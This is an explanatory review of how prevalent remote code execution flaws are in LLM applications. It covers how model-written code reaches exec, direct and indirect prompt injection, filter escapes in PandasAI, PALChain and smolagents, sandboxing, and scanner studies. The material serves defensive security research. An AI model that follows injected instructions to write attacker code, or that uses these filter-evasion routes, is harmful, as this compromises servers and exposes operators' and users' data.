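# Measured prevalence of remote code execution flaws in deployed LLM applications

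## How a language model's output becomes running code

Remote code execution (RCE) is a class of security flaw that lets an attacker run commands or code of their choice on a server over a network. The attacker can then usually read the server's files, copy its passwords and keys, and attack neighbouring machines, so security teams rank RCE among the worst flaws a server can have. RCE is much older than large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In recent years, however, researchers have been finding it in LLM applications, which send user input to a language model and act on or display the reply. Some of these applications pass the reply to a Python interpreter, a command shell or a database, so a user who can influence the reply may be able to run code on the server.

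Researchers and security companies report very different figures for how many applications have this flaw, in large part because they counted different things. Their choices of what to count are hard to understand without some idea of how a model's text becomes a running program.

### A sum over a spreadsheet

OpenAI's developer documentation gives a simple example. A user uploads a spreadsheet file with a column of amounts (10, 20 and 30) and asks for the total. The model writes a short piece of Python code, a computer runs it, and the answer is 60.

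Suppose a small company offers this as a web page, built the way *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes. The user uploads the file and types a question. The company's server inserts the question into a prompt template, which is prewritten text with a gap in it. The template in PandasAI, a library for questioning tables in plain language, includes the number of rows and columns and an instruction to write Python code that answers the question that follows. The server sends the completed prompt to the model and gets text back. In this case the text is a short, valid Python program that reads the amount column and adds it up. The server passes that text to a function such as Python's `exec`, which runs a string as a program. The program computes the total, 60, and the server displays it on the page.

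A language model only produces text, and conventional software always carries out any action based on it. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) illustrates this with a calculator feature in LoLLMs, an open-source hub for working with many different models. Text at the top of each conversation describes a function for calculations and the format for requesting it. When a calculation is needed, the model writes the function's name and a formula in that format. Ordinary Python code then finds the request in the reply, looks up the name in a list and calls the function, which evaluates the formula. This arrangement is usually called tool calling, and from outside it can look as if the model were operating the computer. Reiner looks for the vulnerability at the point where the software acts on the model's text.

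### The same route with a different request

An attacker can type into the same question box but word the text so that the model writes harmful Python, such as code that lists the server's files or opens a connection back to the attacker's machine. The application inserts the text into the same template and passes the model's reply to `exec`. The attack is only text until `exec` runs the code on the server, with all the application's permissions. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes a similar sequence in a chart-drawing application and also places the danger at the point where the server evaluates the returned code.

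An attacker can get the model to write their code through prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text, and indirect when the attacker hides it in material the model will later read. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for a screening model to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early description of the indirect form and demonstrates it on real systems, including Bing Chat. In the spreadsheet application, if the template includes the cells' contents in the prompt, an attacker could leave instructions in a cell and wait for an unsuspecting colleague to upload the file. A tester who types only into the question box would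 miss this attack.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. David C thinks the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's template and the user's question as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. Reiner's experience fits this view. Two plain attempts to get attack code through the model failed, but a reworded third attempt worked. A newer model than the 2024 one Reiner used might have resisted longer, but the spreadsheet application would still depend on every reply being harmless.

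Security analysts describe such routes with terms that predate language models. A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters a program. A *sink* is a function, like `exec`, that does something dangerous with its input, such as running it as code, a shell command or a database query. *Taint* is a label that an analysis tool attaches to data from a source and keeps on that data as the program copies and transforms it. A taint-style vulnerability occurs when tainted data reaches a sink without an adequate check. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source for existing sinks.

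The scanner in *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's reply as the source and looks for paths from it to 236 known sinks. It discards a path if the developer wrote the whole prompt in advance, because then no outsider can influence the reply. As *Sightline* (2026) points out, no code describes what happens between prompt and reply, so tools have tended either to lose track of the data at the model call or to treat the whole reply as tainted.

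### Framework, application, deployment

Most developers don't need to write the template and the call to `exec` themselves, because they can take both from an LLM framework, a library such as LangChain or LlamaIndex for building LLM applications. The spreadsheet page is one such application. A deployment is one running copy of an application, with its own machine and settings, and a popular application may have thousands. A flaw in a framework does not necessarily make an application built on it vulnerable, and some deployments of a vulnerable application may not be exploitable.

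A framework function that runs the model's reply without checking it is a flaw in the framework, and it may receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues found 20 flaws across 11 frameworks, 19 of which allow remote code execution (RCE). Three of the 20 are not model-mediated, because they start from a loaded file or a direct call to the framework's web interface. A flaw is model-mediated if an attacker can exploit it only when the language model takes part. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a formal test for this distinction.

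A framework's flaw affects an application only if the application calls the vulnerable function and lets outside text reach it. An application that imports the framework for another purpose is unaffected, and one that offers a menu of fixed questions is probably unaffected too. Liu and colleagues attacked 51 applications that they had reason to suspect were vulnerable. They achieved RCE on 16, and failed on three others because those applications restricted what users could enter.

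Whether an attack works also depends on how the application is deployed and configured. A remote attacker cannot connect to a copy of the spreadsheet application on an analyst's laptop that is closed to the network, although a malicious file could still reach it. LangChain's agent for analysing tables requires the developer to switch on an option named `allow_dangerous_code`, which is off by default, and LangChain warns in its documentation that the agent needs a sandbox. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, PandasAI's maintainers responded to a code execution flaw in versions up to 2.4.3 by adding configuration parameters that let users choose the security settings for their own installation. An attack can therefore succeed on one server and fail on another running identical software, and nobody can tell which server is vulnerable by reading the published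 source code.

### When running code is the point

The spreadsheet application was designed to run programs that a model had just written. *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025), a benchmark of interpreter security, lists debugging, advanced mathematics and data analysis among the tasks that models do better with a code interpreter. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* and Anthropic's *Code execution tool* both present code execution as a standard feature for developers. Langflow is a visual tool for building LLM applications, and its *Security* page describes its interface as a code execution platform. Langflow does not isolate users who share one process, so whoever deploys it must provide that isolation.

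Whether a user's ability to run code is a flaw therefore depends on what the code can reach. If the interpreter behind the spreadsheet page can open only the uploaded file, an attacker who takes it over can only do calculations on a file they already had. If it runs inside the web server's own process, the attacker may get the database password and other users' spreadsheets. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in an industry list of LLM risks, identifies passing model output to a shell, `exec` or `eval` as a route to RCE, and adds that the impact grows when the application grants the model more privileges than end users should have. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's newer list for agents covers code that runs "without proper isolation or review". LangChain advises developers to assume that the model may use any access in any way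 its permissions allow, and to grant read-only credentials where those are enough.

Filtering the code takes less work than isolating it, and developers have often tried that first. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares the problem with classic web injection and accordingly recommends strict validation and neutralisation of model output. This works well for output with a narrow expected format, such as a date or a product number, but badly when the expected output is a program, because developers have to anticipate every route to a dangerous function. NVIDIA's security testers got past PandasAI's filter through libraries that its trusted libraries had imported. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* concludes that the only reliable boundary is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what executed code can reach.

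Other filters have also failed. Reiner broke out of the LoLLMs calculator even though it allowed only mathematical functions, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) records an escape from the restricted Python executor in smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library. People have called all three mechanisms sandboxes, so a survey that relied on that label would count the applications using them as protected.

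### Containers, hosted sandboxes and the browser

A container is an isolated environment on the same machine, with its own set of files. If the spreadsheet application starts a fresh container for each piece of generated code, the attacker's program still runs, but it can access only what the developer put inside. Auto-GPT, an early agent program, did this with the container software Docker. Liu and colleagues traced two paths in Auto-GPT from a user's request to code execution and counted no vulnerability there. They also note that containers reduce efficiency and that an earlier flaw let code escape the container. If a company puts the whole application into one container, including the generated code, the container protects the host machine but leaves the application's keys and data within the attacker's reach.

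A hosted sandbox runs the generated code on the provider's machines instead of the developer's server. OpenAI runs generated Python in what it describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, which expires after 20 minutes without use. An attacker who takes over this disposable machine can still reach the uploaded files and anything else the developer passed in, which is why OpenAI recommends keeping secrets outside it. Whether the attacker can send any of this data out depends on the network settings. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents allow outbound connections by default, though the spreadsheet example in the documentation turns them off. Oracle's *Code Interpreter* has no external network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues for restricting both files and network, because code with open network access can send out whatever it can read, and code with unrestricted file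 access can escape the sandbox and reach the network.

The application can also have the user's browser run the generated code, using Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a web page. The server delivers a page containing the code but doesn't run it, which closes this route to RCE on the server. Someone who types a malicious request attacks their own browser tab. With indirect injection, the code runs in the victim's tab, under the limits a browser places on any web page. The few public applications that Liu and colleagues found working this way load more slowly and support fewer libraries as a result.

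### What to ask of a prevalence figure

Liu et al. achieved remote code execution (RCE) on 16 of 51 applications (31%). He et al. scanned 4,772 open-source repositories and flagged 75 (1.6%). Both figures can be correct because the first counts successful attacks on applications and the second counts repositories flagged by a scan.

Liu and colleagues counted applications on which an attack worked, while the study by He and colleagues counted repositories with at least one suspicious path from a model's reply to a sink, in code that may never have run on a public server. Those 75 repositories contain 101 such paths, and only 74 of the paths lead to code or command execution. The others involve files, network requests, email and, in one case, a database.

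Liu and colleagues picked applications that called vulnerable framework functions, or whose market descriptions matched keywords taken from applications that did. Because this sampling frame (the list from which a study draws the applications it examines) was limited to suspected cases, their 31% is not a rate for LLM applications in general. The rate also depends on whether the 13 of 51 applications that failed because of internal errors are counted. Excluding them raises it to 42%.

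The most convincing evidence of a flaw is an end-to-end exploit, an attack shown to work from the user's input through to an effect on the machine. A path in source code suggests a flaw but doesn't prove it. Developers confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities that He and colleagues reported, so counting only confirmed cases gives a rate of at most 0.15% from the same scan. That standard is surely too strict, because a developer's silence doesn't show that the report is wrong.

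Liu and colleagues tested LangChain 0.0.232, released in 2023. LangChain has since moved riskier features into a separate experimental package and made the table agent require an opt-in setting, so a developer starting today is less likely to introduce the same flaw by accident. Neither change protects servers that were set up in 2023 and never updated.

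## Counting flaws from public vulnerability records

The easiest way to study these flaws is to read reports of known ones. When someone reports a flaw in open-source software, the report often becomes a CVE entry or an advisory on GitHub, a site where developers publish and maintain code. It usually lists the affected product and versions, a description of the flaw, a severity score and a link to the fix. Researchers can collect these records and sort them by cause without running the affected software or attacking anyone.

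Public vulnerability records can show that a kind of flaw exists in real products, how an attack on it works and what the developers did about it. Researchers can also use old entries to test other methods, and one benchmark for code scanners was built from 35 known flaws in such records. But entries don't show how many running copies are vulnerable, and most don't show whether attackers have used the flaw.

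### Does the attack need the model?

Vulnerability records take more work to sort than to collect, because they have no field for whether a language model was involved. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mention LLM-related terms and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. Each advisory gives a standard weakness type, such as code injection, but the label is the same whether an attacker typed the code or a model wrote it. Shifat and colleagues had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to learn which involved language models, and they found that 33 did not.

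Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the software libraries that 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and demonstrations, depend on. They found 1,229 CVE entries for those libraries. Pillow, which handles images, had the most critical entries (36), followed by LangChain (24). Nearly half of the applications (49%) depend on at least one library with a known flaw, but this is not the share that are vulnerable, because an application may never call the faulty part of a library. Most of these flaws also have nothing to do with a model. Several of the same researchers later reviewed the 1,229 entries and found only 11 in which an attack had to involve a model.

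*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reports that result and defines a model-mediated flaw as a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs". To apply the definition, an analyst traces the attack from the attacker's input to the damage and asks whether it would still work without the model. If the attacker in the spreadsheet example could send Python straight to the function that calls `exec`, the flaw would not count as model-mediated, even though the product is an LLM application.

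CVE-2024-11394, in Hugging Face's Transformers library, fails for a similar reason. A malicious model file runs the attacker's code as soon as a program loads it, before the model produces any output. A flaw in LangChain's LLMMathChain passes because the attacker has to get the model to write an expression that the library then evaluates. The model can also take part by choosing a tool, filling in its arguments, or producing output that later code mishandles. vLLM, a program for running models on a server, had a flaw of this last kind in the code that reads the model's tool requests, and the flaw allowed remote code execution.

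### Forty-one flaws in 2,888 records

The dataset built with this test, LiLCVE, starts from the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays bounties for flaws in AI software. Searches for the components' names in three public databases returned 1,489, 550 and 1,751 entries, which left 2,888 after duplicates were removed. Five security researchers, each with more than three years' experience, then labelled every record independently. They identified where the attacker's input enters, reconstructed its path to the vulnerable operation and decided whether the model was necessary. They settled disagreements by discussion and kept doubtful cases out of the model-mediated group.

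The paper does not report how often the five agreed before they talked. Shifat and colleagues had two people sort 100 advisories by type of LLM risk, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). So judgements of this kind are fairly repeatable, but a different team would probably not produce exactly the same list.

The five researchers judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to language models. The remaining 116 described flaws in LLM systems. An attacker could exploit 75 of these without the model but needed the model to exploit the other 41. In 20 of the 41, the software runs code or expressions that the model generated. Seven involve generated database queries, seven involve tool actions, four involve the display of model output and three involve its parsing. The 20 are not an exact count of RCE flaws, because flaws in the other groups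 can also lead to code execution, as the one in vLLM does.

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. The paper gives conflicting figures for how far this exceeds the share among other flaws. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5 points higher than for other flaws in LLM systems and 30.3 points higher than for conventional software flaws. In the body, the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The body also reports 15.5 as a difference in repair rates, so that number may have been put in the abstract by mistake. Outside data fit the body's figures better. Of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, 59 (20%) are critical, which would make the gap about 31 points.

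### Fifty popular agent applications

Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, studied agent applications, where model-mediated flaws were more likely. These applications let a model pick tools and use them over several steps. The researchers listed 123 such projects and kept the 50 with the most GitHub stars, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are frameworks rather than applications. For each project, they searched the CVE database, the project's own advisories and its GitHub issues, where people publicly report bugs, and they found 221 vulnerabilities in total.

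They then relabelled all 221, partly because some of the official weakness types were wrong. For instance, one code injection flaw was recorded as missing authorisation. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 cases, and the most severe, with an average score of 9.24 out of 10 against 7.89 for the whole collection. That may also explain much of the severity gap in LiLCVE, where about half of the 41 flaws involve running generated code.

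In 52 cases, the most common cause, the application passed the model's output to a tool without proper filtering. In another 15, it did the same with the user's input. The paper doesn't report how many of the 48 code injection flaws are among the 52, so neither number is a count of model-mediated RCE. The paper's broader category of "agent-specific" flaws, with 82 cases (37.1%), is looser than the necessity test. One example is a LlamaIndex search function that pasted the user's text directly into a database query, which could let an attacker take over the server without the model writing anything.

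Shen and colleagues found 52 flaws of one kind in 50 projects, while the LiLCVE team found 41 of all kinds in 230 components. The two lists of projects differ, and Shen's team also counted flaws reported only in bug threads, without an official entry. Even so, 41 looks like an undercount of what people had already reported.

In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) classified 529 flaws from 77 open-source projects and traced 24 to model output that the software failed to check. Eleven of the 24 led to code or command injection.

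| Collection | What the researchers searched | Flaws examined | Flaws involving model output or actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Libraries used by Hugging Face applications | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |
| LiLCVE | Components on huntr's list | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Open-source LLM projects | 529 | 24 | 4.5% |
| Shifat and colleagues | Sample of GitHub advisories with LLM terms | 100 | 12 | 12% |
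| Shen and colleagues | Popular agent applications | 221 | 52 | 23.5% |

The definitions behind these counts differ somewhat, but the choice of projects probably affects the percentages more. A collection that includes an image library will have a low share of remote code execution flaws, while one restricted to agents will have a high share. All five percentages are shares of recorded flaws, so they don't measure how many applications are vulnerable.

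### Whether the fixes hold

Many entries name a version in which the developers fixed the flaw, but those flaws may not all be closed. Shen and colleagues found that developers had tried to fix 159 of the 221 flaws, taking a median of 11 days, a mean of 30.3 and at most 209. Developers ignored or disputed the reports of another 52 flaws. For the remaining 10, they acknowledged a risk but did nothing. Most of those 10 involved model output going to a tool.

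Of the 159 attempted fixes, 104 closed the flaw, 12 closed it only if whoever installs the software configures it properly, and 43 (27%) left it exploitable. Of these 43 failures, 24 involved flaws in which model output reaches a tool. The collection has only 52 such flaws, so at least 46% of the attempts to fix them failed. For all other flaws, the failure rate was at most 18%.

Developers mostly used filters, which they applied to 93 flaws. They used an isolated environment for two. LangChain's PALChain, which answers arithmetic and logic questions by running Python that a model has written, shows how filtering can fail. At first it ran the code unchecked. After a CVE entry in 2023, the developers banned certain imports and functions, but researchers soon found a function the ban had missed. The developers added it to the list, and researchers got around the list again through Python's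 features for inspecting its own objects. A LangChain developer later wrote that filters of this type were "impossible to guarantee", and the team moved PALChain into its experimental package. By Shen and colleagues' standard, the move is a weak measure because the code still works as before for anyone who installs that package. Of the 43 failed fixes, 17 consisted only of such a move or a written warning.

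Some developers doubt that the problem is theirs to solve. A Langflow developer replied to one report that even a sandbox would not keep malicious users out, and that administrators should not let clients run code at all. A developer of MetaGPT, an agent that writes and tests software, answered that security always involves a trade-off with functionality. That reply is partly reasonable, since a program that tests other programs has to run them.

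The LiLCVE team also tested AI agents that repair code. For the 116 flaws in its dataset, the team prepared 429 tests that attempt variants of the attack and 411 that check normal functions. A repair counted only if it blocked every variant and kept the normal functions working. The attack tests replayed prepared malicious output instead of calling a live model, so they measured whether the surrounding software was safe, not whether a model would resist the attacker.

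Five repair agents, each paired with four models, fixed 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws on average. That is 10.8 percentage points lower than for other flaws in LLM systems and 15.5 points lower than for conventional flaws. Results depended heavily on the model. The agent OpenHands fixed 22 of the 41 flaws with GPT-5.2-Codex but only 3 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models will probably do better than this average.

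The gap in repair success between model-mediated flaws and other flaws is also less certain than the paper suggests. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for model-mediated flaws as for other flaws (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). Adjusting for programming language, severity, year and repair agent together raised the ratio to 0.78. The paper gives no interval for that figure, but one of similar width would include 1, the value for no difference.

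Among the agents' failed attempts that produced a patch, about 72% passed one set of tests but not the other. In one case, a model's SQL could make LlamaIndex create files on the server. The repair agent blocked dangerous words in the SQL, which also rejected harmless queries containing a name like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers had instead set the database to refuse the operation, however the query was worded.

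### Why the records cannot give a rate

Calculating a prevalence rate requires the number of vulnerable applications and the number examined. Public vulnerability records give a distorted count of vulnerable applications and don't show how many applications were examined.

Much of the distortion comes from which projects researchers search. Bounties attract them to particular projects, and 348 of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied (66%) came from the bounty platform huntr. LiLCVE's list of components came from the same platform. A project that huntr doesn't pay for may have few entries simply because fewer people have searched it.

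Popularity also raises a project's count, because more people search it for flaws. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April, more than twice as many as Shen and colleagues found in 50 projects over several years. The first 73 came from a single coordinated audit. OpenClaw may well be less secure than most software, but the total can't establish that, because few other projects have had so many people searching them at once. Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the text that the model reads, so they contain little about prompt injection.

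The total also depends on what counts as one flaw. *ASTELD* (2026) reports figures for OpenClaw ranging from just over 10 published CVEs to more than 100 advisories, depending on who was counting. Suwansathit and colleagues' larger collection includes 77 advisories about the component that decides which commands OpenClaw may run. The researchers trace all 77 to a single mistaken assumption, that software can tell what a command will do by reading its text. These could reasonably be counted as 77 flaws or as one. The same question arises on a smaller scale with PALChain, where two escapes from its filter have separate CVE entries.

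Other flaws never reach the records because nobody accepts the report. LlamaIndex's developers told one researcher that their security policy generally makes SQL flaws ineligible for a bounty or a CVE. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Some policies that cover AI exclude prompt injection.

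Closed products are a larger gap, since the collections described here cover open-source software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes two 2025 tests of proprietary agent systems, which a count of open-source advisories would have missed. The tests found remote code execution in some cases. The testers blamed weak protection against prompt injection and too much reliance on pattern matching and on users to review actions.

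Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The gVisor sandbox's developers did this with several flaws that later received CVE entries. According to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), one fix was in a public release 370 days before the entry appeared, and another 445 days before. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found six CVEs in other software that people reported only after a patch was available. Researchers could measure these delays because the flaws eventually got entries. If nobody files an entry, the flaw is missing from counts based on CVE entries. Shen and colleagues searched bug threads for such flaws, but that works only if someone discussed the flaw in public.

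Delay also means a collection is soon out of date. LiLCVE covers 2023 to 2025. *AgentLens* (2026) lists CVE entries from 2026 for code injection through text that an attacker plants in a project's README file, in code comments or in the replies of an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. A newer collection might therefore contain a larger share of indirect attacks like these than LiLCVE does.

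Better reporting would reduce these problems, but the second number would still be missing, because nobody files an entry for an application found to be safe. Wang and colleagues began with 567 relevant open-source projects and ended with flaws in 77. For the other 490, the public records don't show whether a project passed a careful security review or never had one.

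## Scanning thousands of repositories for unsafe data flows

Researchers who scan source code know how many projects they examined, so they can calculate the prevalence of flaws, which they cannot do from public vulnerability records. Because a scan requires only each project's code and a program to analyse it, it can cover thousands of projects, including ones that nobody has checked for flaws.

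Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* that two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, do not recognise a model's reply as untrusted data. Neither would trace the path from the model to `exec` in the spreadsheet application. Marking every reply as untrusted would address this, but Xu and colleagues warn that it produces many false alarms. TaintP2X, which He and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, starts by marking every reply as untrusted and then tries to remove the false alarms.

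### From a reply to a warning

This invented fragment has the same structure as the spreadsheet application:

```python
def ask(prompt):
    reply = client.responses.create(model=MODEL, input=prompt)
    return reply.output_text

def answer(question):      # text typed by a visitor
    code = ask("Write Python code to answer this: " + question)
    exec(code)

def self_test():           # for the developer's own use
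    code = ask("Write Python code that adds 10, 20 and 30")
    exec(code)
```

Both `answer` and `self_test` run code that a model has just written. A visitor can influence the code in `answer` through the question, so `answer` has a real flaw. No outsider can influence the request in `self_test`, so a warning about it would be a false alarm.

The scanner first finds where a model's reply enters the program. He and colleagues compiled a list of 97 functions that return a model's reply, 49 from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and 48 from other libraries such as LangChain. The scanner parses the code instead of searching its text, so it can recognise a function on the list even if the developer has given the library another name. In the fragment, it would find the call to `client.responses.create`.

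However, `answer` calls that function only through `ask`, the developer's own wrapper, and no fixed list can include every developer's wrappers. The scanner therefore extracts the code around each known call and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the surrounding function also acts as a source. If so, the scanner adds that function to its list, so it then treats `ask` like the other 97.

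Next the scanner traces the data with Pysa, an open-source analysis engine. It records where each variable in a function gets its value and where the program uses it. In `answer`, the variable `code` gets its value from `ask` and goes straight into `exec`. Larger programs pass data through many functions, so the scanner works from both ends. It marks every function that a model's reply can reach, working forward from the sources, and every function that can supply a sink's input, working backward from 236 sinks. A complete path has to run through functions with both marks, and the scanner checks each of these for an unbroken connection. It would find two paths in the fragment, one through `answer` and one through `self_test`.

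DeepSeek-V3 then helps prune the results. It drops the path through `self_test` because the developer wrote the whole prompt in advance. It keeps any path whose prompt includes a function's parameter, such as `question`. This rule can keep paths that visitors don't control, since the parameter's value may come only from the program's own code.

For the remaining paths, the model works through the functions one at a time and judges whether any check along the way would stop an attack. Its instructions include known attack patterns, ways of evading filters and common causes of false alarms. `answer` has no check, so the scanner reports it. If the developer had added a filter, the model would have had to decide whether the filter works. That is hard to judge, as LangChain's developers found when researchers kept getting past their filter for PALChain.

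### From 41,266 repositories to 75

He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories whose code contained both a model client and a sink. They scanned the 4,772 with at least 50 stars, about 12% of the total. The sample excludes software that calls a model but contains no sink, so the share of flagged projects among all software that calls a model would be lower than the 1.6% they found. It is probably not much lower, because Python's standard function for opening files counts as a sink and nearly all sizable programs use it.

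The effect of the star threshold is harder to guess. Popular projects have more people looking for flaws, but often also more features that could contain them. He et al. acknowledge that their sample may exclude flaws in new or little-known projects. Some of the repositories may also be libraries, tutorials or research demonstrations rather than applications.

Of the 101 paths in the 75 flagged repositories, 74 lead to code or command execution. Fifty of these end in `exec` or `eval`, 22 start a separate program or a shell command, and two load a software module. The paper counts the paths of each type but doesn't count the repositories that contain them. The other 27 paths can account for at most 27 repositories, so between 48 and 74 repositories have a path to code or command execution, a rate of 1.0% to 1.6%.

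The researchers describe two successful attacks. AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI, writes and runs Python code from a user's description. The researchers got past its filter and created a file on the host machine. In gpt-engineer, which edits a codebase on instruction, they created a file in the system administrator's directory, outside the folder where the tool is meant to work. This second attack did not run any code, although attackers can often use the ability to write files to do so. The developers of both tools had written checks to prevent such attacks, but the checks were inadequate.

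### How many known flaws the scanner finds

A scan misses some real flaws and reports some false ones. Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. He and colleagues measured recall on 35 known flaws. They took 17 from the studies behind two earlier tools, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, and found the other 18 on bug bounty platforms and in vulnerability databases.

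TaintP2X found 27 of the 35 flaws (77%). LLMSmith, which Liu and colleagues built to find RCE in frameworks and applications, found 17, and AgentFuzz, which attacks running copies of agents, found 7. These totals understate how well LLMSmith and AgentFuzz perform, because they could not analyse many of the cases. LLMSmith could not handle 13, all of them database, file or network flaws. Of the other 22, all code injection flaws, it found 17 and TaintP2X found 18. AgentFuzz could not run on 23, of which 19 were in the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. Of the 12 it could test, it found 7 and TaintP2X found 10.

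For someone looking for RCE, the main advantage of TaintP2X is that it can cover thousands of projects, because it doesn't need a working installation of each one. How many flaws it misses is uncertain. Even if the 35 flaws were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 61% to 88%. They aren't a random sample, because 19 of them come from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two of the most closely studied projects in the field, and all 35 had already been found. Recall could be quite different on thousands of less familiar projects.

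### False alarms and totals that do not match

To measure what each part of the scanner contributes, He and colleagues ran it on the 4,772 repositories with some parts switched off.

| Parts in use | Reports | Real flows | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracing from the fixed list of sources | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| Path tracing and wrapper discovery | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36% |
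| Path tracing and the model's review of each path | 111 | 69 | 42 | 62% |
| Path tracing, wrapper discovery and path review | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Everything, including the check for fixed prompts | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68% |

Without a language model to prune the results, almost two-thirds of the reports were false alarms. The two pruning steps removed 132 of the 168 false alarms, but also 17 of the 95 real flows. Many of the remaining false alarms occurred because the scanner mistook another function for a model call, because the developer had used the sink in a harmless way (for instance, to start a program without going through a shell), or because a runtime check would have blocked the path.

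The paper's numbers do not fully agree. It lists 78 real flows that the full scanner found and only 4 that it missed, which makes 82, not 95. The 78 also matches neither headline figure, which are 75 repositories and 101 paths. The table seems to count repositories, because its first two rows add up to 4,772 once the unflagged ones are included. The paper does not explain the differences.

The difference between 75, 78 and 95 hardly affects the overall rate, since all three are between 1.6% and 2.0% of 4,772. It matters more when correcting for the scanner's precision. The paper's conclusion calls the 101 paths "valid", so they may be what remained after the researchers removed false alarms by hand. If so, multiplying the 75 projects by the scanner's 68% precision would remove the same false alarms twice.

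"Real" in the table also refers to a valid path in the code, not a successful attack. To check the language model's judgements, three security experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen paths and agreed closely with the model (Cohen's kappa of 0.85). The team also tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude in place of DeepSeek-V3, and more than 91% of the path reviews came out the same, so the result does not depend much on the choice of model. However, several models can make the same mistake.

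### What seven confirmations are worth

He and colleagues sent 40 of their most reliable findings to the projects' maintainers, who confirmed 7 and fixed 5 of them. The researchers held back the others mainly because an advisory or the documentation already covered the risk, the potential harm was small, or the path was in test or demonstration code that no production system uses. These unreported paths still seem to be included in the total of 101, so some of the 75 projects may have no flaw outside test or demonstration code.

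Seven out of 40 is 17.5%, but the other reports were not necessarily wrong. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) reported flaws in 36 ordinary JavaScript packages after producing a working exploit for each one. Only 3 maintainers acknowledged the reports. Treating the unacknowledged reports as false alarms would mean dismissing 92% of these working exploits.

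Some maintainers never answer a report, and others accept the facts but don't consider them a flaw. Shen and colleagues put both cases in one category, so their records don't show which maintainers disagreed and which never replied. They quote a LlamaIndex developer who wrote, "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL", and who thought people building on LlamaIndex were responsible for using the feature safely. A scanner could therefore trace every step of an unsafe data flow correctly without the maintainers confirming a flaw.

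The seven confirmed cases therefore set a floor under the results of the scan and reveal little about the other 33.

### What the source code does not show

Python programs can choose which function to call or which module to load while they are running, and they can also write and run new code. A scanner that follows the function calls written in the source code may lose track of the data at any of these points. He et al. name these as blind spots of their tool.

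The scanner also covers only Python. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) collects 67 LLM agent repositories, 51 of them written mainly in Python. If that is typical, a Python scan leaves out about a quarter of agent projects, including important ones such as OpenClaw. Xu and colleagues tested their method on six flaws in OpenClaw's TypeScript code, all of which a Python scan would have missed.

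A dangerous function in the code is only weak evidence of a flaw. Cui found 23,866 sensitive operations in the 67 repositories, an average of 356 each. These include running commands, opening files and contacting other machines, all of which agents do in normal use. The analysis traced some relevant input to 9,821 of the operations (41%). It also found a possible safeguard next to 42% of the operations that run code dynamically, but could not determine whether the safeguards work.

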